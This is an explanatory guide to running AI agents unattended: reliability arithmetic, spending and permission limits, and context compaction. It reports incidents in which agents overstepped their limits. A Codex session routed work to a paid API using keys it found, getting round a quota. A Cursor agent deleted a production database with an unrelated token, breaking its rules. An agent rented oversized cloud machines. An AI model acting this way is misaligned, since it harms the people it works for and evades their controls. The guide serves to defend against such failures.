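# Running AI systems unattended for hours or days: health checks, resource limits and degraded operation

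## What a long run consists of and why its length matters

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses each action and ordinary software carries it out. Agents write and test code, gather research material, answer email and monitor other systems. Early agents worked for a few minutes while a person read along. Many now work for hours or days, often overnight, and the person who started the work sees little besides the result.

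An AI system running unattended can fail in the same ways as any other computer service: machines crash, networks drop and disks fill up. A language model can also misread an instruction in the first hour and build on that mistake for the next nine, while every machine keeps working normally. The operator therefore needs limits on what the system may spend and access, tests of whether it still works properly, a way to recover and a way to stop it. To design these, the operator must understand what happens during a run (one continuous piece of work by an AI system, from start to stop, including any restarts) and what changes as the run gets longer.

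### The agent loop

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, short pieces that average about three-quarters of a word in English. Its context window limits how much text it can take into account at once, and the larger windows hold about a million tokens. It keeps nothing between calls, so each call must include everything the model needs for its next decision.

The harness, the software around the model, supplies that text. Suppose someone asks an agent to find out why a program's nightly tests fail and fix the program. The harness combines the request with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends everything to the model. The model outputs a tool call, a request in a fixed format, in this case to run the tests. The harness runs them, adds the output to the text and calls the model again. The model's next tool calls are to read a file named in the test output,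 then to change that file, then to run another test. The loop ends when the model responds without a tool call or the harness reaches a preset limit. The full record of the model's actions and their results is called the trajectory.

The text grows with every turn, so a long run outgrows the context window. If the standing text takes 5,000 tokens and each turn adds 2,000, a million-token window has no room for another turn after 497. At one turn a minute, that takes a little over eight hours. Osmani (2026) points out in *Long-running Agents*, a practitioner's survey, that model performance declines well before the window is full. The harness therefore has to drop or summarise old text at some point, and an agent in its twentieth hour no longer has the full text of its first.

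### Running time, lifetime and time horizon

People use "long-running" in several senses, and the differences matter to whoever operates the system. In the plainest sense, a process computes for hours or days and calls the model perhaps thousands of times. For example, Osmani cites Anthropic's report of coding runs that lasted more than 30 hours in internal tests, and OpenAI has described a coding run that lasted 25 hours.

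Other agents exist for weeks but compute only now and then. *Long-running agents*, a developer guide from the cloud company Cloudflare, gives the example of a project-management agent that checks deadlines every morning, looks at progress every half hour and reacts to incoming messages. After about two minutes without work, the platform removes it from memory, and the next alarm, web request or email starts it again. Over 30 days, an agent that is active 1% of the time computes for about seven hours, but the half-hourly check alone starts the project agent 1,440 times. Each time, it has only what it wrote to its database and has lost any variables in memory, running timers and half-finished network requests. Its operator worries less about what a crash would destroy, which is the main concern with a process that computes without a break, and more that an alarm will never fire or that the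 saved state will no longer match the world.

The best-known statistic about long tasks is the "time horizon", which measures task length by how long people take. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes one for each leading model, using a method from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025). The researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and have the model attempt the same tasks. They then fit a curve of the model's success rate against the human time and find the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that the figure does not measure how long an agent can act alone. It also says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a task that takes a person eight hours might take an agent two.

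*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest value as 27 hours for the best public models, on a new and harder set of tasks. The value was about one hour in March 2025 and now doubles about every 3.6 months.

That is very fast progress, but a 27-hour horizon is the task length at which half the attempts fail, so it doesn't justify leaving a system alone for 27 hours. METR (2026) notes that some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more before automating them is worthwhile. Nobody has measured a 99% horizon, which would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each length band. The estimates are also imprecise. For Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, METR gave 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Horizons were 40 to 100 times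 shorter for tasks in which the model had to operate a computer by looking at its screen.

The horizon can also understate what is feasible. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because they don't depend on one another. An agent that spends a month on thousands of small checks may therefore never face a long task in METR's sense. A large total of agent time doesn't necessarily mean long runs, either. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the heaviest users inside OpenAI ran more than 60 hours of agent work a day, using many agents in parallel.

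### Fault, error and failure

Reliability engineers distinguish between "failure", "error" and "fault", which people mix up in everyday speech. The usual definitions come from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie, Randell and Landwehr, 2004). A failure is the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error.

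An agent that reconciles a company's accounts might have a file-reading tool that returns only the first 1,000 lines of a file, without a warning. This defect is a fault, but it does no harm for months because the files are short. One night the ledger reaches 1,200 lines, and the agent reads an incomplete copy into its context. This is an error, but it hasn't yet affected anyone outside the system. Five hours later the agent emails a wrong total to the finance department, which is a failure.

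A person reading every step during those five hours might have noticed the cut-off file at once. In an unattended run, the error remains until an automatic check finds it or it does damage, and meanwhile the agent keeps producing work that depends on it.

### How errors compound

The simplest explanation of why length matters is that each additional step adds another chance of failure. Suppose a task has n steps, each step succeeds independently with probability r, every step must succeed, and nobody corrects errors. The whole task then succeeds with probability rⁿ. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a 100-step task succeeds about 37% of the time.

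| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | practically 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A run with ten times as many steps needs a per-step error rate about ten times lower to have the same chance of success. Short trials reveal little about how agents will differ on long runs. Over ten steps, an agent with 99% per-step reliability succeeds about 90% of the time, and one with 99.9% succeeds about 99% of the time. Over a thousand steps, the first almost never succeeds, while the second succeeds about 37% of the time.

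*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tests whether real agents follow the formula, using 10,664 trajectories from nine models. The models did four kinds of task, and a simulator checked every answer exactly. In three of them, the model was given a sequence of operations and had to keep several account balances, track one variable among distractions, or edit a short string of characters. In the fourth, the agent followed a hidden chain of nodes and had to call a tool at each one to find the next, so it couldn't plan the route in advance. Mittal compared three curve shapes for each of the 36 pairings of a model with a kind of task. The geometric curve, rⁿ, fitted best in 28 of them. In the other eight, success held up to some critical length and then dropped.

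Success rates fell most sharply on the hidden chain. Seven of the nine models solved it every time at two steps (Mittal writes eight, but the published results show seven), and at sixteen steps the best of the nine managed 33%. One of them, Qwen2.5-72B, always succeeded at two and four steps, but succeeded 87% of the time at eight and 13% at sixteen. The formula predicts a smaller drop, since a constant r that gives 87% at eight steps gives about 76% at sixteen. The model was getting less reliable as it went along, and Mittal found the same across the longer trajectories. Average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last, and an agent that had made one mistake rarely recovered.

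Mittal also tried to separate the effect of the number of steps from that of the amount of text. In one condition the model saw the whole history, and in another it saw a shortened history with some state carried over. The model did worse with the shortened history. Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about a third with the full history (a fitted slope of -0.44) and by half with the shortened one (-0.69). Mittal thinks this is because trimming removes the model's own earlier reasoning, which it still needed. This is a useful warning for anyone who trims context to save money. But the sequences stopped at 32 short operations, so the result has little bearing on a run of many hours that has overflowed its context window and can't keep its full history.

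Another reason for caution is that the tasks are synthetic, and Mittal acknowledges that open-ended work may behave differently. The models, which include GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and a Llama model with about a billion parameters, are also small or old by the standards of late 2026. Finally, the success rates on the hidden chain are all multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests about 15 attempts per figure. With 15 attempts, a result of 13% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 4% to 38%.

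The paper's projections for real workloads don't follow from its reliability figure. Mittal gives a mean per-step reliability of 0.61 and projects from it a success rate of 0.42 for tasks of 8 steps and 0.24 for tasks of 100. But 0.61⁸ is about 0.02, and 0.61¹⁰⁰ is effectively zero. Perhaps the published figures are averages over models and tasks that vary widely in reliability. If half the model-task pairings had a reliability of 0.99 and half 0.23, the mean would be 0.61, and average success would be 0.46 at 8 steps and 0.18 at 100, with nearly all the successes coming from the more reliable half. The paper doesn't describe such a calculation, though. An operator should ignore the projections and, as Mittal also recommends, measure r on the work at hand.

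### What correction does to the arithmetic

The formula assumes that a wrong step stays wrong. Suppose a check after each step catches 95% of wrong results, never rejects a right one, and makes the agent retry after each rejection. If each step is 99% reliable, an attempt produces a right result that passes the check with probability 0.99, and a wrong one that passes with probability 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005. An accepted result is therefore right with probability 0.99 / 0.9905, or about 99.95%. The chance of success rises from 37% to 95% over 100 steps, and from 0.004% to 60% over 1,000 steps. This takes about 1% more attempts, plus the resources used by the checks. Even a check that catches only half of the errors raises the 100-step figure to 60%.

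The errors that matter in a long run are the ones that nobody catches or nobody can undo, and their rate can be far lower than the model's overall error rate. A coding agent has an advantage because it can run the tests, see them fail and edit the file again, losing only a few minutes. An agent that has sent a payment to the wrong supplier can't fix the mistake by repeating the step. A check also won't help much if it is based on the same misunderstanding as the agent's work, because it will pass the same error every time.

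The long coding runs are hard to explain without this kind of correction. If each step had a 99% chance of success and no errors were corrected, a run of a thousand dependent steps would succeed about once in 23,000 attempts. Companies publish their successes but rarely the number of attempts, so these runs can't be used to estimate how often such work succeeds, but they do rule out odds that low. Kwa and colleagues attributed the growth of time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

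Figures from ordinary work support this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks worth two to four human hours and 35% of those worth four to eight. With a constant error rate and no correction, doubling the length of a task would square the success rate, so 46% would drop to about 21%. Part of the difference between 35% and 21% may come from the mix of tasks, through the same averaging effect as in Mittal's projections, because some kinds of work are easy for the agents at any length. In OpenAI's breakdown, the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 25% of those that involved writing code for serving models to users.

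METR saw a similar split with GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model with a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent that averages 50% can therefore do many tasks reliably and fail many others however often someone restarts it.

### Software ageing

Some faults depend more on elapsed time than on the number of decisions. A program may take a little memory for each request and never release it, leave files locked, or accumulate small rounding errors. It can then fail on the tenth day after working on the first, even though nobody has changed its code. Huang, Kintala and colleagues described this as software ageing in *Software Rejuvenation* (1995).

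A well-documented case comes from outside AI. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot missile battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia had been running for more than 100 hours when it failed to track an incoming Iraqi Scud missile. The Scud hit an army barracks and killed 28 Americans. The US General Accounting Office (1992), in *Patriot Missile Defense*, traced the failure to the way the battery's computer kept time.

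The system clock counted time in whole tenths of a second. To predict where the radar should look next for a target, the software converted the count to seconds by multiplying it by one tenth. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, so the computer's 24-bit registers truncated it, leaving a value too small by about 0.000000095. In 100 hours the clock counts 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000 tenths of a second, so the calculated time was off by 3,600,000 × 0.000000095, or about 0.34 seconds. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time. The accounting office calculated that the area the radar searched had shifted by 687 metres.

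After one hour, the same fault produces a timing error of 0.0034 seconds and a shift of 7 metres, which a short test would be unlikely to reveal. After 8 hours the shift is 55 metres. The Army later estimated that the radar would lose its target after about 20 hours, when the shift reached 137 metres. The fault (a truncated constant) was there from the start and the error (a wrong time) grew with every tick, but no failure could occur until a missile arrived. *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (Skeel, 1992) adds that programmers had put a more accurate conversion into some parts of the software but not others, so the inaccuracies no longer cancelled out.

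The Army knew part of this beforehand. Israeli data had shown a shift after 8 hours of use. Officials assumed that nobody would run a battery for much longer than that, but they had a correction ready by 16 February. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Restarting the computer would have reset the clock to zero in about a minute, and planned restarts rely on the same reasoning. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

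An agent system can age in its ordinary software, like any other program, and also through the data it accumulates. Regular shutdowns clear the memory of an agent like Cloudflare's project manager, so a slow memory leak has little time to grow. Its database persists through the shutdowns, however, and conversation history, finished tasks and old schedules pile up there over the months. Cloudflare warns that three months of unmanaged conversation will exhaust the context window long before the project ends. The guide recommends a nightly clean-up job that archives tasks completed more than 30 days ago and deletes the records of finished workflows after a week.

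## Setting limits before the start: permissions, money, tokens, time and machines

Cloudflare's nightly clean-up job works because someone sets it up before old data becomes a problem. Operators also need to set limits on money, running time and access to other systems before an unattended run starts. Nobody will be there to refuse an expensive or dangerous request, so software has to be configured to refuse it.

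### The run's written terms

The prompt that starts an agent usually describes the task and little else. That is enough when a person works alongside, because the agent can ask about the rest. An unattended agent needs the answers in advance, and so does whoever has to judge the next morning whether the run went properly. For an agent that repairs failing nightly tests, the written terms could look like this:

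| Term | Example |
|---|---|
| Goal | All nightly tests pass on a separate branch of the code |
| Invariants | Every existing test stays in place and unchanged; the main branch and customer data stay untouched |
| Authorised actions | Read the code, edit files on the branch, run tests on one isolated machine, call one named model |
| Budget | $60, 60 million tokens, 8 hours, no cloud machines |
| End conditions | The tests pass; any part of the budget runs out; a test still fails after five different fixes; the next step needs an action that isn't on the list |
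| Contact | The engineer on call, by phone until 11 p.m.; after that the agent saves its work and waits |

An invariant is a condition that must stay true throughout the run. Without the first invariant in the table, the agent could reach its goal by deleting the failing tests. The end conditions cover bad outcomes as well as success, since an agent told only to continue until the work is done has no reason to stop if the work proves impossible. The agent may take only the authorised actions, because a list of prohibitions would have to anticipate every unwanted action the agent might take.

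Some terms may need to change during a long run. *Argus* (Argus Team, 2026) describes a system for research projects that last for days, and writes its working contract as K_t = (ι, o_t, c_t, v_t). Here ι is the user's standing intent, and o_t, c_t and v_t are the objective, the known constraints and the criteria for checking the work at step t. The intent stays fixed. The other three can change, but only with evidence, a record of the change and approval from whoever has the authority to give it.

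This procedure is needed because an agent that changes its target may have discovered that the target was wrong, or it may have failed and settled for what it could finish. The finished product looks the same in both cases. The test-fixing agent might find that one test checks a feature the company dropped last year. Removing the test would be sensible but would break an invariant, so the agent should record what it found and leave the decision to the contact. The Argus Team reports that its expert users valued the system's refusal to continue when an objective was too vague, though this is the users' impression and was not measured. On a benchmark of 731 software tasks, the system declared 35 blocked instead of reporting them complete.

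A model follows most instructions in its prompt most of the time, but each important limit also needs a mechanism that enforces it when the model doesn't follow it.

### A limit for each resource

The next table gives example limits for the test-fixing run. A gateway is a separate service that forwards an agent's requests to the model provider and can count or refuse them.

| Resource | Example limit | What enforces it |
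|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 200 per run, 10 per minute | Harness for the total, gateway for the rate |
| Tokens | 60 million per run | Gateway |
| Money | $60 per run | Gateway, backed by a hard limit on the provider account |
| Wall-clock time | 8 hours per run, 20 minutes per command | Operating system for the run, harness for each command |
| Child processes | 100 at once | Operating system |
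| Memory | 8 GB | Operating system |
| Disk and logs | 50 GB for files, 1 GB for logs | Fixed-size disk volume, log rotation |
| Cloud machines | None, or two of the smallest type | Credential and cloud account policy |

Calls and tokens need separate limits because each call resends the accumulated text. At the rate in the earlier context-window example, the first 100 calls process 10.4 million tokens and the first 200 process 40.8 million, so doubling the calls roughly quadruples the tokens. At an assumed average price of $1 per million tokens, 200 calls cost about $41, and a $60 limit lets a run exceed that estimate by almost half. An operator with records of similar runs can start from the highest usage among the successful ones and add a margin.

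Default settings may not limit every resource. By default, the harness for AgentCore, a service for running agents from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, limits each invocation to 75 cycles of reasoning and action and one hour, and the virtual machine underneath to eight hours, but it sets no token limit. With the growth described above, 75 calls use only 5.9 million tokens. But if the first tool call returned a 500,000-token file, the other 74 calls would resend it and add 37 million tokens. Anyone who raises the time and cycle limits for a long run should therefore add a token limit too.

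The operating system should limit child processes, the programs an agent starts. On Linux, a control group allows the harness and everything it starts to be limited as one unit. When the group reaches its process limit, new processes fail to start. When it reaches its memory limit and the system can't free enough memory, the system kills a process in the group, and other programs on the machine keep their memory. A time limit on the whole group also stops child processes that would otherwise keep running after the harness exits.

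Disk space runs out gradually, and once the disk is full everything stops, including the agent's attempts to save its state. A failing program that writes a 20-kilobyte error report ten times a second produces 17 gigabytes of logs a day. Log rotation protects the disk by deleting the oldest entries once the logs reach a set size, but it can also delete the evidence of what went wrong. The trajectory and saved state therefore belong on a different volume from scratch files and ordinary logs.

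Cloud machines need an expiry time as well as a maximum number and size, because they keep costing money after the run that created them has ended. Providers set quotas to keep the service stable for everyone, so the limits are far too high to protect a single customer's budget. AWS, for example, allows 5,000 active agent sessions per account by default in two of its US regions.

### Hard and advisory limits

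A hard limit stops the activity when usage reaches it, while an advisory limit only sends a notice. OpenAI's *Spend limits* describes both for the company's API, the interface through which programs call its models. Requests still go through after a spend alert, but they return an error once spending reaches a hard limit. An administrator enters the monthly amount on a settings page and turns on a separate switch to make it a hard limit.

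The effect of a spending limit on OpenAI's API has changed over time. According to the settings page quoted in Simon Willison's *OpenAI: Managing your work in the API platform with Projects* (May 2024), requests beyond the limit "will be rejected". Later, users complained in the forum thread *Monthly Budget Limit Silently removed* that the limit for a whole organisation had become an alert without any announcement. In another thread, *Project limits not being respected*, a user reported that OpenAI's support staff had said project limits only triggered notifications and the documentation was wrong. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) dates the current hard limits to 22 July 2026. Someone who set a limit in 2024 would have lost its protection without touching the setting. To test whether a limit is enforced, an operator can set a $1 limit on a spare project, exceed it and see whether requests fail.

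Even hard limits act late. OpenAI warns that spending can slightly exceed the limit. Google's limits for its Gemini models in AI Studio take about ten minutes to act, according to PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs*, and the customer pays for any usage during the delay. In a Google forum thread, *~500$ in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle* (2026), one user reported charges of €1,006.55 despite a €600 limit. A ten-minute delay could explain the excess only if the project was spending about €40 a minute, so the limit may have taken much longer to act.

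Google Cloud offers similar caps for four of its services. Each cap covers one service in one project. When a cap takes effect, requests already in progress continue, and rented machines and storage keep costing money. Service resumes only after someone lifts the cap. If they lift it to restart a job but don't also raise the amount, that service can run without a cap until the next month.

AWS budget alerts don't stop spending unless the customer adds an enforcement step, according to AWS re:Post's *Governing Amazon Bedrock costs* (Bedrock is the AWS service for calling AI models). Even then, enforcement can still come too late, because AWS calculates budgets from billing data that can be 24 hours old, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026).

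### Reserving money before each step

These delays arise because providers add up charges after the work. A gateway can avoid them by reserving money before each call. It uses the input length and the maximum output length to calculate the most the call could cost. It then subtracts this amount from the remaining budget, or refuses the call if too little is left. When the call finishes, the gateway returns the unused part to the budget.

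Reserving each call's maximum cost before it starts makes the biggest difference when many calls run at once. Suppose $3 of the budget remains and ten agents are each about to make a call that could cost $2. If the gateway only compares past spending with the limit, it lets all ten start, and the run can end $17 over budget. With reservations, the first call reserves $2 and the other nine have to wait, because only $1 is left. If the first call turns out to cost 80 cents, the available balance rises to $2.20 and another can start. The disadvantage is that the run slows down near the end of the budget, as calls wait for money that earlier calls may not need.

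AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends checking budgets before each call and outside the agent's control loop. It also recommends separate limits per reasoning cycle to catch a runaway loop, per task to catch work that adds up within one request, and per day to catch high usage that continues across many tasks.

Purchases also need a limit on the total. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* (2026) gives the example of an agent that places a series of orders, each below the amount that needs approval, which together exceed the budget. If orders under $500 need no approval, an agent can place 40 orders of $490 and spend $19,600 without anyone approving it. AWS's *Enable safe agentic payments with built-in guardrails using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments* describes a payment feature for agents that sets a maximum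 total and an expiry time for each payment session and enforces both outside the agent's code.

The period a limit covers also has to fit the run. Baker (2026), in *Google shipped hard monthly spend caps for AI agents*, notes that Anthropic and AWS now set limits per session or run, while OpenAI and Google set them per month. A run that goes wrong on the first night of a month can use up a $600 monthly limit, and every other program on the account then stops working until someone raises the limit or the month ends.

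### How much a runaway run can cost

When no hard limit stops a run, its cost depends on how fast it spends and how long it takes to stop:

loss = spending rate × (detection delay + time to stop)

The detection delay is the time between a fault starting and someone or something noticing it. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* describes a case from a report by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. An accounting agent got into a loop and made more than 15,000 calls in under an hour, running up about $50,000 in charges and disrupting ongoing business transactions.

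Averaged over a full hour, this is 250 calls and $833 a minute, though the actual rate was higher because the loop took less than an hour. If an alert had arrived after 5 minutes and an engineer had taken another 15 to log in and stop the agent, the company would have paid about $16,700. A $200 hard limit, checked before each call, would have stopped the agent after about 14 seconds and 60 calls. A limit that acted ten minutes late, as Google's can, would have allowed another $8,300 of spending. At the same rate, a loop that ran unnoticed from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. would have cost $400,000.

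The operator can reduce every term in the formula. Limited to ten calls a minute, the accounting agent would have spent $33 a minute, or about $670 during a 20-minute response. Eight unwatched hours would still have cost $16,000, so a rate limit doesn't replace a limit on total spending. On the time to stop, *Runaway Agent Issue*, a bug report about AgentCore, describes ending a loop by withdrawing the agent's permission to call the model. The change took 30 to 60 seconds to spread through AWS, which would cost $420 to $830 at the accounting agent's rate without the limit. It also cut off every other session with the same permissions. Giving each run its own credential (the key or token a program presents to prove what it may do) lets an operator stop one run without stopping the rest.

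A much lower rate of spending is still expensive if nobody notices for a day. In May 2026 an agent asked to join DN42, a network on which hobbyists practise running internet infrastructure, so that it could index the network. The main record of what followed is *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* by Lan Tian (2026), a participant in the network. The agent told the network's administrators that its instructions didn't let it write code in shared repositories, and asked them to register it. But its operator had given it full access to an AWS account.

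According to InfoQ, the agent rented five machines with 48 virtual processors each, plus supporting services, for a job that community members thought would fit on a $5-a-month server. It then applied its setup template repeatedly, duplicating everything. Tutorial of Life (2026) adds that DN42 members deliberately gave it pointless tasks to run up its costs. The operator stopped it after about 24 hours, citing "much charges on card", and later reported a bill of $6,531.30, which AWS reduced to $1,894.

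Kelly, who writes for the software vendor Waxell, points out that all of this comes from Lan Tian's account and the operator's own messages. The operator was asking for donations in cryptocurrency, which is a reason to treat the amount with caution. If the amount is right, spending averaged $272 an hour.

AWS logs a new machine within minutes, up to a day before its cost appears in the billing data. InfoQ therefore recommends alerts for new machines, with spending alerts only as a backup. With such an alert and a total response time of 20 minutes, the loss would have been about $90 at the average rate. An account policy against large machine types would have blocked the agent's first request.

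### The Codex case and why limits belong on the credential

A developer called dev112 described another unexpected bill on OpenAI's forum, in *My codex session hit its subscription limit* (2026). In mid-July 2026, dev112 split a large image and video analysis job among ten sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The sessions ran on a ChatGPT subscription, which covers usage up to a quota for a fixed price. OpenAI bills its API separately, by the token. Each session had instructions to keep working until its batch was complete, along with a list of prohibitions. The list ruled out the ChatGPT website but not the paid API, because dev112 had no plan to use the API. After years with another coding agent, Claude Code, dev112 also expected any agent to stop and ask before spending money.

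One session reached its quota and then, by dev112's account, wrote scripts that sent the remaining work straight to the paid API, with Google's Gemini as an alternative. The scripts read their keys from the configuration file of dev112's application. According to dev112's later correction to the post, this file was at the top of the project, a few levels above the session's own folder. The session checked that it could find OpenAI's server, and it wrote the script for the next batch while the first requests were pending.

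On 19 July the scripts made 1,917 requests to OpenAI and used 62.2 million tokens, costing about $453. Google also charged for the Gemini requests, but dev112's live application used the same key, so nobody could work out the agent's share. The OpenAI account had a $600 monthly limit with alerts at 80% and 100%, but July's spending reached $812.47. OpenAI did not introduce hard limits until 22 July. Automatic top-ups also charged the card three times, for a total of $329.25. A prepaid balance without automatic top-ups works as a hard limit, because requests fail when the credit runs out.

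The charges showed up on the billing page. Codex's request log contained none of the calls because a Python program that Codex had started read the key and called the API directly. The API's request logging could have recorded the calls, but it was off, and turning it on later doesn't recover past traffic. An operator who reads only the agent's log will miss anything the agent's child processes do.

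This is one user's account. OpenAI's support staff confirmed that the company bills such scripts as API usage and said it was reviewing the case. The order of events is doubtful, though, because in the transcript lines that dev112 cites, a script's code comes at the very beginning and the quota message at the very end. A session that has used up its quota also can't call its model to write new code. Unless the session reached the limit more than once, it probably wrote the scripts before reaching it, and they kept running after the session stopped. In a later reply, dev112 describes the session as stopping at the limit while the scripts ran outside it.

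In either order, the subscription quota couldn't have prevented the bill, because it counts only what Codex sends through the subscription. A program that Codex starts can use any key it can read, and only the provider sees every request made with that key, so the limit has to apply to the key or its account. For a run that should use only the subscription, the right API budget is zero, and the simplest way to enforce it is to keep paid keys where the agent can't read them. dev112 has since added a rule against paid calls to the instructions, which is also worth having but depends on the agent following it.

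Runs that do need paid calls should each have their own key. OpenAI's hard limits apply to an organisation or a project, so a run needs its own project to have its own limit. In dev112's case, an organisation-wide limit would have been too loose even if it had been hard. The rest of July's charges came to about $359, so even if all of them had come before the burst, a $600 limit would still have let the scripts spend about $241.

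A stricter arrangement keeps the real key in the gateway. The agent gets a temporary token that only the gateway accepts, and a firewall blocks direct connections to model providers, so child processes have to go through the gateway too. The gateway can also count spending at several providers against one budget. As Baker notes, each provider's cap covers only that provider's charges, so a limit at OpenAI would not have reduced the Gemini bill.

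The credential should also work only for certain models and for a limited time. InfoQ reports that attackers stole access keys from a three-person agency and spent $14,000 on Claude models through Bedrock in a day. The agency's application needed only a small, cheap model and should have cost less than $100, but its keys worked for every model. An expiry time limits how long a stolen or forgotten key works. For an eight-hour run, a key that expires after nine hours is enough. OpenAI has offered short-lived access tokens since May 2026 and added expiry dates for ordinary project keys in September.

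### Harm that a budget can't limit

Deleting a database costs nothing and takes one request, so limits on money, tokens and time don't prevent it. In April 2026 the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The company's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the deletion took nine seconds.

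The agent was working in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a problem with a credential. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data, using a token from an unrelated file. Crane's company had created the token to manage web addresses, but the token also allowed its holder to delete anything in the account. The volume contained the live data, and Railway's API deleted it immediately without requiring confirmation. The next morning, the car rental businesses had no record of the customers who arrived to pick up cars.

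The agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. When Crane asked for an explanation, it listed the rules it had broken. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of what caused its action, but the case does show that a rule in a prompt is only advisory. Detection and alerts couldn't have helped much either, because even with an instant alert, the data would have been gone before anyone could respond.

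A narrower token would have prevented the deletion. Crane writes that Railway didn't offer one. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replies that tokens for a single project did exist, but admits that the page for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. A token for one project can still delete everything in that project, so the staging system needs its own token that can't reach production. A token for web addresses should ideally not be able to delete storage anywhere.

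The backups were also a weak point, because Railway kept the ordinary ones with the volume. They seemed to have disappeared with it, so Crane had to restore a copy that was three months old. Railway also had off-site disaster backups, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway recovered the data, apparently in full, by 27 April.

PocketOS was fortunate that these copies existed and that Railway used them. Earlier that month, another customer had lost a volume through the same interface, and a Railway employee told them in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that such deletions were immediate and permanent. To be sure of recovery, a company needs its own copy in an account that the agent's credentials can't access. With a backup every six hours, it would then lose at most six hours of bookings.

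Railway has since changed its interface so that every deletion waits 48 hours, during which the customer can undo it, as its website already allowed. This gives people time to notice a mistake, but the delay has to be longer than the system runs unattended. A deletion at 5 p.m. on Friday becomes final at 5 p.m. on Sunday, 16 hours before anyone returns to the office at 9 a.m. on Monday.

Deletion also seems to be more common than runaway spending. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, the security company Cyera counted 137 incidents in which AI agents did real damage. About half involved deleted data or code, while either 10 or 19 involved financial harm (the page gives both figures). A vendor's collection of known cases isn't a representative sample, and companies may be more willing to discuss a lost database than a large bill. Even so, the count suggests that permissions deserve at least as much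 effort as budgets.

In both cases, the agent did the damage with a credential from a file it could read, which neither dev112 nor Crane had given it. Before an unattended run, the operator can log in to the machine under the agent's user account, search for keys and tokens, and check what each one allows. The operator should remove any that the written terms don't call for.

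## Keeping the task and its state across context windows

The written terms of a run only help while they are in the text the model receives. When a run outgrows the context window and the harness removes old text, the terms can disappear along with old test results. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that the model no longer receives discarded text in later steps.

Most harnesses shorten the history when the context window is 90 to 95% full, according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026). In the earlier example, where each turn adds 2,000 tokens, a harness with a million-token window and a 90% threshold first does this after about 450 turns. If it runs one turn a minute and cuts the history to 10,000 tokens each time, it does this three times in a day. With a 200,000-token window, it does this 17 times.

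### What each method loses

| Method | What the model still has | What it loses | How the loss shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the oldest text | The latest turns | The request, the rules and early decisions | The agent repeats old work or breaks a rule it used to follow |
| Hide old tool outputs | Its own earlier text and actions, plus recent outputs | Earlier file contents, test results and web pages | The agent reads files again, or relies on a result it can no longer check |
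| Summarise | A summary, sometimes with the latest turns | Whatever the summary leaves out, often reasons and limits | Work continues smoothly but goes beyond its limits |
| Start afresh from files | What earlier sessions wrote down | Everything else | The new session guesses, redoes work or treats the project as finished |

Dropping the oldest text is the simplest method but the worst for preserving instructions, which usually come first. In tests by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (*Lost in Context Compaction*, 2026), a harness that kept only the five latest turns lost almost every instruction from the start of the conversation.

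Hiding old tool outputs is less drastic. The harness replaces each one with a short placeholder and keeps the model's reasoning and actions. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) compared this with summarising on a standard set of software tasks. Agents with hidden outputs solved about as many tasks at a lower cost. But the history still grows, so a very long run eventually needs a second method.

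Summarising, which engineers call compaction, is the usual default. The harness asks a model to summarise the work so far, then replaces the history with that summary in the next call. Salle and colleagues tested this with frontier models from early 2026 on long tasks such as reproducing machine-learning papers and rebuilding existing programs. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether the harness summarised at 160,000 or 380,000 tokens. The older GPT-5.3-Codex did worse with frequent summaries on the paper tasks, scoring 0.38 at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens or more.

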